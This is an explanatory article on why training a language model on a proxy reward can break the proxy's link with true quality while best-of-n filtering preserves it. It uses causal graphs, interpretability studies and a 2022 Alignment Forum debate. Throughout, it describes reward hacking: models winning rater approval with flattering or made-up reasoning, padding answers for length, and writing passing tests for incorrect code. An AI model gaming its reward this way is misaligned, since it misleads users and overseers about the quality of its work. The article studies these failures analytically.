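# How training on a proxy reward can break its link with true quality, and how filtering outputs differs

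## What links a proxy reward to true quality, and how can the link break?

Developers want language models to give correct and useful answers, but this *true quality* is slow and expensive to check. They often improve a model by optimising a *proxy reward* instead, which is a score that tends to be high when the answer is good. This works as long as higher scores go with better answers. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that this link tends to break once someone optimises the score.

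Pressure toward a higher score can come from training or filtering. Training changes the model's internal weights so that its answers score higher. Filtering draws several answers from the unchanged model and keeps those that score best. In December 2022, participants in an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, debated whether this difference matters. One argument was that training can destroy the correlation between score and quality that made the score useful, while filtering preserves it. This argument relies on the statistical distinction between observing that an answer has a property and giving it that property.

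### Models, scores and two ways of using them

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, a rule that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions is called a *policy*. A language model is therefore a policy, written π(y | x). The *base model*, π₀, is the model before the optimisation under discussion.

A *reward model* is a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. The usual way to build one, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is to take a language model, add an output that gives a single score, and train it to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy, which is the language model being trained, produces responses and the reward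 model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced. The simplest kind of filtering, *best-of-n*, samples n responses from the base model, scores them all, and returns the top one without changing any weights.

Both methods produce a different distribution of responses from the base model's, and the standard measure of how different is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

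KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), summing over responses y

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the base model answers "yes" to a question half the time and the new policy does so 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, ignoring ties. A response that outscores a fraction u of the base model's responses becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the new distribution gives the formula. The divergence is therefore 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and only about 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000.

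RLHF has no such formula. Developers often add a *KL penalty* to the training objective, which discourages the policy from diverging from the base model. But KL is a poor measure of how hard a method has optimised. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

### Three ways to get a correlation

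Suppose that among the base model's responses the longer ones tend to be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* gives the natural list of explanations for any such correlation between A and B: A causes B, or B causes A, or some third thing causes both. (The entry adds that the principle does not seem to hold universally, so the list is a guide and not a law.)

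All three are plausible for scores on text. Length might cause quality, as when adding missing steps improves a proof. Quality might cause the proxy, as when a rater approves of an answer because it is correct. Or the two might share a cause, as when including more facts makes an answer both longer and more useful to the reader. This last case, which Gao and colleagues use as an illustration, shows that length can predict quality even though padding an answer does nothing for the reader. A scatter plot of length against quality could look the same in all three cases.

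### Finding a long answer and making an answer long

In an invented example of the difference, a base model writes 100 answers, half of them informative. Informative answers are usually long and uninformative ones are usually short, but an answer's quality depends only on whether it is informative.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 40 answers, 36 good | 10 answers, 9 good |
| Uninformative | 10 answers, 3 good | 40 answers, 12 good |
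| All | 50 answers, 39 good | 50 answers, 21 good |

In the first row, 90% of the answers are good at either length, and in the second row, 30% are. In the bottom row, though, length is strongly correlated with quality. Of the 50 long answers, 39 are good, so P(good | length = long) = 0.78, against 0.42 for the short ones. Selecting the long answers is an example of *conditioning*, which means looking only at cases where a variable has a certain value, without changing whatever produced that value.

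If we now pad every short answer with filler until all 100 are long, 60 are still good, assuming the filler does no harm. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(good | do(length = long)) = 0.60. The probability is also 0.60 if we trim every answer without losing any facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines such an *intervention* as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable.

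Writing i for whether an answer is informative, the two quantities are:

P(good | length = l) = Σ P(good | i) · P(i | length = l)

P(good | do(length = l)) = Σ P(good | i) · P(i)

Seeing that an answer is long raises the probability that it is informative from 0.5 to 0.8, but making it long leaves that probability at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and get migraines. In that example, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If someone else decides whether she eats one, her chance is 0.26 either way.

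A reward model that sees only length, and predicts quality as well as it can on these 100 answers, gives each long answer 0.78 and each short one 0.42. Its average score, 0.60, is exactly right. Padding every answer raises the average score to 0.78 but leaves the share of good answers at 0.60. With best-of-4 sampling and the same reward model, at least one of the four samples is long about 94% of the time, so the returned answer is good about 76% of the time. This gain in quality is real, though drawing more samples cannot raise the share of good answers above 0.78. RLHF intervenes on the model through weight updates rather than padding answers directly, and it takes some work to establish which variables that intervention affects and by what route.

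### When has the link broken?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy: its correlation with the true reward must be positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes cases such as optimising the exact negative of the true reward, where the result would be terrible but nobody would say that a good measure had gone bad. In the paper's example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary human drivers, but the definition allows them to differ by any amount in situations that ordinary drivers never get into. *Reward hacking* then means optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below what the base policy achieved, so a collapsed correlation alone does not qualify.

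The threshold matters because optimising a proxy can go wrong even while the proxy stays correlated with the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation for agents in four simulated environments, early in training and again at the end. The correlation was lower at the end but still high, and it was negative in only one environment. The agents still pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

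A correlation describes how the outputs of one policy differ from one another, not how their averages change when the policy changes. For example, if longer answers tend to be better and training adds the same 200 words of filler to every answer, length will still correlate with quality as strongly as before, even though the added words are worthless. A high correlation in a trained model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the training helped.

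### Length in real reward models

A good deal of evidence supports the length example, though some counts against it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that, in three RLHF settings, increases in reward came largely from longer outputs. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, and this reproduced most of RLHF's downstream improvement over the starting models.

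A length-only reward has no information about content, so gains from training on it could mean either that longer answers really were better or that the evaluation also favoured length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a review of this work, accepts the second explanation. It cites AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark whose agreement with a chatbot leaderboard rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when researchers controlled for length. That supports the second explanation for chat, but such a modest increase doesn't rule out some real benefit from length.

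A reward model can learn to favor length even when length has no effect on preference. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a simulation where length and content share a common cause, but length has no causal effect on preference. The reward model gets an exact measurement of length but only a noisy one of content. An ordinary regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length carries information about content that the noisy measurement misses. As a result, each unit of padding raises the reward by about 0.53 units. A regression that first removes the part of each variable that length predicts brings the weight close to zero. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups length with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of a truthful answer, and builds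 a reward model whose scores respond less to both.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *RATE* that much of the supposed length bias in reward models may come from confusing correlation with cause. If long responses in a test set are also more helpful, a reward model that ignores length will still give them higher scores. To isolate the effect of one attribute, they have a language model rewrite each response to change only that attribute. Rewriting also fixes typos and tidies the prose, so they have the result rewritten again to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites, which have both been tidied in the same way.

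A test of the method added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The naive comparison suggested that initial vowels lowered the reward model's scores, while the double rewrite correctly estimated an effect near zero. On several leading reward models, the method also estimated much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did.

The two findings are probably compatible. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's causal sensitivity to an attribute affects the behaviour of a policy trained on it. A policy can very easily make its answers longer, so it might learn to exploit even a small causal effect of length on reward. But the reported size of a reward model's length bias depends heavily on whether researchers observed answers that were already long or lengthened answers themselves.

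### Where the proxy sits

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from parent to child, and siblings share a parent. Sorting proxies by whether they are parents, children or siblings of true quality shows which links hold when someone acts on the proxy.

| Position of the proxy | Example | Effect on quality of changing the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of quality | Number of relevant facts | Quality rises, until more facts stop helping |
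| Child of quality | A rater's approval | None |
| Sibling of quality | Length, through informativeness | None |
| Disconnected | A phrase that happened to be common in a small sample of good answers | None, and the correlation may well vanish in new data |

The word "alone" matters in that table because an action can also raise a proxy by raising quality. A correct answer can win a rater's approval this way, but an answer can also win approval by sounding confident. An employer who hires on a test score is likewise relying on a sibling of job performance, since skill causes both. The test keeps its value for as long as candidates can raise their scores only by becoming more skilled, but if the questions leak, they can memorise the answers instead. We can therefore tell from a proxy's position whether an optimiser could raise it without raising quality, but what happens in practice depends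 on whether the optimiser does so.

Parent proxies, which are causes of true quality, are safer than other proxies but can still fail. For example, money probably does make people happier up to a point, but someone who keeps maximising it past that point gives up free time and friends.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) refine a scheme of four types that Garrabrant had proposed earlier. In all four, someone optimises a proxy and gets less of the goal than they would have if the original relationship between the two had held, but the reasons differ.

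*Regressional* failure is the mildest kind, and every imperfect proxy has it. If the score is quality plus independent noise, selecting high-scoring answers partly selects for noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. A higher score still always means higher expected quality, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must be happening when quality eventually falls in their experiments.

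*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A correlation between length and quality observed in answers of 50 to 500 words is weak evidence about answers of 10,000 words. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type by cause. In *model insufficiency*, the learned relationship was a simplification that fitted well only over the observed range, such as a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. In a *change of regime*, the relationship was correct where people observed it but is different elsewhere. For example, an anemometer is accurate until the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for.

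*Causal* failure needs an intervention. The correlation did not come from the proxy causing the goal, so moving the proxy leaves the goal behind. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the intervention can land:

- On the proxy itself. Padding an answer is an example, and so is a teacher who simply changes the grades.
- On an intermediate step between goal and proxy. If correctness makes a rater confident in an answer and the confidence produces the score, a persuasive tone can supply the confidence directly.
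- On the shared cause. Make all 100 answers in the earlier table informative and 90 of them will be good. Length will also stop predicting quality, since long and short answers are now equally good.

In the shared-cause case the correlation vanishes and everyone is better off, at least until somebody goes on using length as a measure.

*Adversarial* failure involves a second agent with its own goals. That agent may exploit a selection rule it knows about, or it may respond to an incentive in a way the designer did not foresee. The second kind is called the *Cobra effect*, after a possibly apocryphal story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people in India to breed them. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies.

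The boundaries between the types are disputed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law, because the measure was already imperfect and gets no worse. It also argues that the adversarial type is too broad. David Manheim agreed that the adversarial type needed more work, and replied that failures among several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which writes up ideas of Justin Shovelain, reclassifies the failures by which part of the causal diagram the optimiser got wrong. Causal failures become mistakes about which arrows exist, and extremal failures become mistakes about the shape of a relationship. Regressional failures become cases where an action affects the measurement by a path that bypasses the target,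 which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant would count as a causal failure.

The disagreement most relevant to training and filtering is over whether causal failure is a separate type. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that someone who only selects among existing cases can make regressional or extremal failures worse by misreading the causal structure, but cannot produce a causal failure. Gao and colleagues treat causal failure as a generalisation of the regressional type, in which noise is a special case of a feature that correlates with the score but has no effect on quality. They say that when length and quality share a cause, selecting for a high reward model score gives longer answers that are no better.

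In an invented example with 100 answers, picking the long ones raised the share of good answers from 0.60 to 0.78. Length helps here only as an indicator of how informative an answer is, since 90% of informative answers are good whatever their length. If the reward model already takes full account of informativeness, selecting on length adds nothing, and any remaining weight on length behaves like noise, which fits the regressional description. But if length is the reward model's only indicator of informativeness, picking long answers improves quality, although padding answers to make them longer does not.

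## How can a trained model be described as a causal graph?

Unlike padding an answer, which changes existing text, training changes the network that produces the text, so we need a causal diagram of the network to work out what training intervenes on. The full diagram is easy to get, because a neural network is already a list of equations in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. It is hard to reduce this diagram to a few nodes with names like "estimate of what is true" while keeping its causal claims correct.

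### The network as a list of equations

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses *structural causal models*, in which every internal variable has an equation that computes it from other variables. All the randomness comes from outside variables, which have no equations. An arrow runs from W to V whenever V's equation depends on W.

In a language model, the internal variables are the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes on the way from prompt to output. A simple layer with incoming activations h and a table of weights W computes the next activations as

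h′ = ReLU(hW)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write out a small network in this way. Each neuron is a variable with its own structural equation, and the weights are the constants in those equations. The layers of a large language model have more complicated equations, but the translation works the same way. The prompt is an outside input.

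The network's last layer gives a probability for each possible token (a word or part of one), and a sampler picks one. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) describes a standard construction that moves all of a causal model's randomness into variables without parents. We can apply it here by drawing a number z uniformly between 0 and 1 and making the token a fixed function of z and the probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the function returns "yes" when z is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the graph of a 200-token response contains 200 copies of the network, each with the same weights but its own z.

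The prompt, the weights and the noise together determine everything else the model computes. Researchers can also measure and set any activation exactly, which Geiger and colleagues point out is unusual. In the weather or an economy, nobody can set one variable and leave the rest alone.

### Setting a value and changing a rule

A network with one input x, one activation h and one output y might compute h = 2x and y = 3h. If x is 1, then h is 2 and y is 6.

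A *value intervention* sets h directly, just as do(length = long) set the length of an answer. If we set h to 5, y becomes 15 whatever x is, because the intervention removes the arrow from x to h for this run.

A *mechanism intervention* changes the equation for h, say to h = 4x. Now y is 12 when x is 1 and 24 when x is 2. The arrow from x to h is still there, and the change affects every input from then on.

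Interpretability researchers mostly use value interventions, and they have several ways to choose the value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses four of them:

- *Zero ablation* sets an activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a separate set of prompts.
- *Resampling* copies the value it took on a different prompt.
- *Patching* copies its value from a prompt that the researcher has picked for the purpose.

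*Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations instead of overwriting them, so the result still depends on the prompt. Geiger and colleagues define a broader class of intervention that maps old equations to new ones, to cover operations that modify an equation without replacing it.

A weight update is a mechanism intervention, meaning that it gives variables new rules. Setting a variable to a constant is a special case of giving it a new rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines the two types this way, calling the constant case *hard* and the general case *soft*. In practice, the main difference between them is how long the change lasts. Adding the same steering vector on every run has the same effect as changing the layer's constant term, which a training step could also do. Training is also much less selective than patching, because a single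 step of ordinary RLHF changes nearly every weight and therefore nearly every equation in the graph.

In the causal graph, the weights affect both the score and the true quality of an answer, so a weight update, unlike padding, can change either or both.

### Training as part of the graph

So far the weights have been constants, and the diagram has left out whatever sets them. A *mechanised* causal graph includes it. In Kenton and colleagues' definition, each ordinary variable has exactly one extra parent, its mechanism node, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. Mechanism nodes can have arrows between them, so the rule for one variable can depend on the rule for another.

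In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70.

Suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1. If the mouse can no longer revise its rule, it keeps choosing right and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 0.30. If it can learn about the change before settling on a rule, it chooses left and its chance is 0.70 again. Hammond and colleagues call a change that comes too late for the rule to adapt *post-policy*, and one that comes early enough *pre-policy*. The mechanised graph shows the adaptation as an arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese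 to the mouse's decision rule.

In RLHF, an arrow of this sort runs from the reward model's parameters to the policy's weights. If developers change the reward model and train again, they get different weights. Once training stops, changes to the reward model no longer affect the weights. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces, because that policy won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

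Best-of-n has no arrow from the reward model to the base model's weights. Swapping the reward model between two prompts changes only which finished sample the procedure returns. In simple cases, a developer can therefore test whether a procedure trains or filters by changing the scoring rule, repeating the whole procedure, and checking whether any of the model's equations differ.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism nodes, and their algorithm for finding agents gives different answers in the two cases. The objection seems right, but it matters less here, because we only need to know which quantities training changes. Even so, the distinction between weights and activations isn't perfectly sharp. A language model's attention layers compute, from the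 prompt, how strongly each position in the text draws on each other position. These numbers are activations, but they act as weights in the next equation.

### Where filtering sits

The score, s = r(x, y), is one more node, downstream of the response. The graph for best-of-n has n copies of the model with the same prompt and weights but separate noise, and each copy's response has its own score. A final node returns the response with the highest score, and no arrow runs from the scores back into the model.

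Filtering changes the distribution of the noise behind the responses we see. Each z is uniformly distributed when the sampler draws it, but not among the returned responses, because some draws lead to higher scores than others. Hammond and colleagues break counterfactual reasoning into three steps: update the distribution of the outside variables given an observation, apply an intervention, and compute the result. Filtering corresponds to doing the update without the intervention.

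Filtering does not, in general, preserve correlations. Suppose a rater approves of any answer that is correct or flattering, and a base model's 100 answers break down as follows.

| | Flattering | Not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 15 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 35 |

Flattering answers are correct 70% of the time and unflattering answers 30% of the time, a correlation of +0.4. Keeping only the approved answers removes the 35 that are neither correct nor flattering. Flattering answers are still correct 70% of the time, but every unflattering answer is now correct, so the correlation becomes −0.3. If correctness and flattery had started out independent, with 25 answers in each of the four combinations, the same selection would have produced a correlation of −0.5.

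The cause is a *collider*, a node where two arrows meet, as in correctness → approval ← flattery. Hammond and colleagues give the general rule that a path through a collider carries no association until someone conditions on the collider or on something downstream of it. Filtering here conditions on approval. It succeeded in raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 77%, but anyone who studied only the filtered answers would conclude that flattery is a sign of error, which is false of the model that wrote them.

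Filtering does preserve something more specific. For a given prompt,

P(good | score = s, returned) = P(good | score = s)

because whether best-of-n returns a response depends only on that response's score and on the other samples, which are independent of it. If 60% of the base model's answers with a score of 8 are good, then 60% of the returned answers with a score of 8 are good too. Training comes with no such guarantee, since it can change the equations that produce the answers. The guarantee can still be worth very little. If the base model's highest-scoring answers are mostly flattery, best-of-n with a large n will mostly return flattery.

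### When is a coarse graph faithful?

A full causal graph of a large model has too many nodes for anyone to reason with. As Geiger and colleagues put it, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but they don't give us understanding. For the argument about training and filtering, we need a much smaller graph, such as one in which the prompt determines an "estimate of what is true" and an "estimate of what will please", and these two estimates determine the answer.

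*Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a small graph like this correctly describes a large one. We assign each node in the small graph a separate group of the network's activations, leaving out any that aren't needed. We then choose a translation rule for each group, which might turn the values of 40 neurons into a "yes" or a "no". The small graph is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention the translation covers, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the small graph.

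Giving the right outputs is not enough, as a small network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows. It computes the larger of two positive numbers:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = ½(a + b + c)

For the inputs 3 and 5, the activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network by dropping c, merging a and b into one node, and reducing that node to a yes-or-no value for whether x₁ is larger. The simplified graph outputs x₁ if the value is "yes" and x₂ if it is "no", which is correct for every pair of inputs.

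They present the simplified graph as an abstraction of the network, but it fails a simple intervention. When the network runs on 5 and 3, a is 2 and b is 0. If we copy those two values into a run on 3 and 5, the node in the simplified graph now holds "yes" while the inputs are still 3 and 5, so the output should be 3. But the network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5, the same as without the change. Although a and b show which number is larger, they affect the output only through their sum, which is the size of the gap between the two numbers.

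The same could happen with an "estimate of what is true". Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A probe can be accurate even if none of the model's later computation depends on the information it detects.

Copying a and b from one run to another was an *interchange intervention*. In general, this method involves running the network on a base input, replacing one group of activations with their values from a source input, and comparing the output with what the coarse graph gives after the same swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many existing techniques, including activation patching, can serve this purpose.

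Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". If the first-pair result is replaced with the one from an input that begins with a square and a triangle, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer should become "true". Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, and overwriting the four neurons for the first pair changed its answer to "true". Every other swap that the algorithm covers also gave the predicted answer, including more than 500,000 combinations in which both intermediate results came from other inputs.

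The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network and the coarse graph agree. If the source input is always the same as the base input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. A perfect score is unrealistic for large language models, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction, with interchange intervention accuracy measuring how close the match is.

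To test the graph with truth and approval as separate nodes, researchers would need prompts on which the two differ, because if they always agree, no swap could distinguish the "true" group from the "please" group. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for the base prompt and "no" for the source prompt, but the rater expects "yes" for both. Copying the "true" group from the source to the base should change the model's estimate of the truth, and should change the answer whenever the coarse graph implies it. Copying the "please" group should change nothing, since the rater's expectation is the same. If it does change the answer, the group carries something besides the rater's expectations.

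A high score would validate the graph for only one set of weights. An update can change which neurons carry an estimate or how they encode it, so researchers would have to repeat the test after further training.

### How well do coarse graphs fit real models?

Much recent work tries to find *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, in real language models. Yavuz starts from an example published by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about The Lion King with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons that Goodfire had found by tracing which components contributed to the answer changes it to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. The neurons Goodfire found clearly matter, but this doesn't establish what they represent or whether the model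 needs all of them.

Yavuz first tested how misleading such a result could be on a much smaller model, using two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons' steady output, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Someone who had run only the zero ablation could easily have concluded that the neurons stored knowledge of capitals.

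A second experiment, on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, gives coarse graphs more support. It used riddles with an intermediate step, such as The Lion King → Simba → Scar. Yavuz set groups of 12 neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 riddles, while random neurons never did. The groups had similar effects on rephrasings of the same riddle but much weaker effects on other riddles, so they were not general-purpose nodes for intermediate answers. Some of the effect was disruption, since values from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer.

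Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This is a single preprint on small models, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing the model's scores for the two answers, without checking what the model would write. Still, if two separate sets of neurons can do the same job, a graph's single node for that job is hard to match to one place in the network.

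Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. They tested two algorithms for this task, and the network implemented both with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Each algorithm also fitted in several places in the network.

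Some of this multiplicity is harmless, because explanations at different levels of detail need not conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail, so there must be more than one, and that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes a similar point about whole networks and therefore requires simplicity. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail fixed and looked for explanations that conflict.

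They suggest that one could accept this and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. That seems reasonable for a model whose weights will not change. It is less reassuring for predicting what training will do, because interchange interventions change the values of variables but not the equations that relate them. Two coarse graphs could predict the same result for every swap in the base model and still imply different effects when the weights change.

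The last difficulty is that mechanisms overlap. Geiger and colleagues think a concept is typically spread over many neurons that also carry other concepts. In their two-neuron example, the network stores two values, u and v, in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so that one neuron holds about 0.94u + 0.34v and the other holds about 0.94v − 0.34u. Rotating the coordinates back recovers both values exactly. But if u and v are both 1 and a researcher zeroes the first neuron, hoping to remove u, the rest of the network recovers about −0.20 for u and 0.56 for v, so the edit has damaged both.

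A researcher who knows the angle can avoid this by intervening along the tilted direction. Such directions can sometimes be learned in trained networks, and Geiger and colleagues report a rotation that reveals the pair-matching algorithm in a network trained on the four-shapes task. A weight update is not confined to that direction. If u were the estimate of what is true and v the estimate of what will please, an update to the first neuron's incoming weights meant to strengthen v would generally change u too, possibly for the better.

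## Why might training break a link that filtering keeps?

The argument that training tends to make a model better at pleasing raters without making it more truthful comes from the December 2022 exchange under a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. One question in the post was whether RLHF is more dangerous than other ways of getting useful work out of a pretrained model, such as choosing a good prompt, or generating 100 outputs and having another model select the best. Shlegeris didn't think so. He knew that many commenters disagreed, but he hadn't found any of the arguments he'd heard from them compelling.

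### The four premises

David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, replied with an argument in four steps:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, raters approve of impressive-looking but made-up reasoning much more than of "I don't know".
2. A model that has learned to predict internet text keeps some of the correlations in that text between the features raters use as proxies, such as looking well reasoned, and the features they care about, such as being coherent and consistent with other information.
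3. Reinforcement learning applies pressure to break these correlations in favour of the proxies.
4. Filtering finished outputs preserves the correlations while optimising, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the features that raters thought they were selecting for.

The second premise is plausible because, in human writing, careful reasoning and the appearance of it usually both come from an author who thought carefully. A base model that imitates such authors will tend to produce the two together.

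The proxy in the first premise is the human rater. In a later comment, davidad distinguished three things one might call the reward: the output of a learned network, a person's thumbs up or thumbs down, and the verdict of a research group with unlimited time to deliberate about a single answer. He was worried about the gap between the second and the third, which even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would not narrow.

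Shlegeris accepted the first two premises and was unsure about the other two, partly because he thought a KL penalty might remove the difference between training and filtering.

The third and fourth premises rely on the idea that selecting among existing cases cannot produce a causal failure. This idea comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first set out the four types of failure and named the causal type "causal Goodhart". Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example at the time, and wrote that most AI systems don't act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem.

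*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a language model that is asked to add unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. When human programmers' code has tests, it is also more likely to be correct, because careful development produces both. A language model can write passing tests without careful development, so the tests no longer indicate much about the code.

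The third premise is worded more strongly than it needs to be. When training rewards approval, an approved answer gets the same reward whether or not it is true, so the correlation is at risk only if the model can get approval more easily than by being right.

### Jenner's causal claim

Erik Jenner, another researcher in the discussion, at first doubted the fourth premise but came to agree that RLHF looked worse than filtering. He explained why with the causal version of the argument. If we treat the model's computation as a causal graph, changing the weights is an intervention on that graph. The model might have somewhat separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings. RLHF could then reinforce the ratings mechanism more than the truth mechanism, which would break the correlation between truth and ratings. He didn't see how filtering could do anything comparable.

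Jenner had several doubts about this. He had not considered the effect of a KL penalty when he first agreed with davidad, and once he did, he was "much less sure now (and more confused)". He did not expect a real model to contain cleanly separable circuits for truth and for ratings. He also said he was pretty unsure what kinds of parameter changes RLHF makes.

Calling a weight update an intervention in Garrabrant's sense raises another difficulty. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that causal Goodhart cannot arise when choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, because the choice doesn't affect how well an algorithm performs. Training could be described in the same way, as a search through possible settings of the weights for one with a high average score. But that search would rely on a correlation between average score and average quality across settings. The tendency of the base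 model's high-scoring answers to be good doesn't establish this correlation, because it is evidence about how answers vary under one setting of the weights.

Lawrence Chan, another participant, initially took Jenner to mean that training can reach outputs that the base model could never produce. Chan pointed out that this would be false, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so enough sampling would eventually produce anything the trained model writes, though the number of samples needed may be wildly impractical. According to Chan, reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences with a probability of around e⁻³⁰ under the base model, and best-of-n would need about ten trillion samples to find one. He added that choosing the best of ten trillion samples was not clearly safe either.

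Jenner answered that his claim was about different solutions with the same score. Even if training and filtering optimize the proxy equally hard, training might reach a high score in a way that doesn't preserve quality. He illustrated this with two correlated random variables.

### The same score by different routes

Let X be an answer's score and Y its quality. Jenner left the strength of the correlation open, so suppose that it is 0.6 and that both variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with a score of x then have an average quality of 0.6x. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has an average score of about 3.24 and an average quality of about 1.94. Only around 1% of the answers chosen this way are worse than the base model's average answer.

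Now suppose we instead change the distribution so that an ordinary sample scores 3.24. If we move only the mean of X, the average quality stays at 0. Half of the answers are then worse than the base model's average, even though the scores are as high as those from best-of-1,000.

Jenner summed this up by saying that parameter updates can destroy correlations in a way that conditioning doesn't. Strictly, the correlation in this example is still 0.6, just as length stays correlated with quality when every answer gets the same filler. But training has changed the average quality at a given score. Under the base model, answers scoring 3.24 had an average quality of 1.94. Under the new model, the average quality at a score of x is 0.6(x − 3.24), so answers scoring 3.24 have an average quality of 0. Filtering leaves the original relationship between score and quality unchanged.

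As Jenner also said, the quality we end up with depends a lot on how the parameters change. To see how much, we can split the score into two mechanisms:

X = 0.6Y + 0.8N

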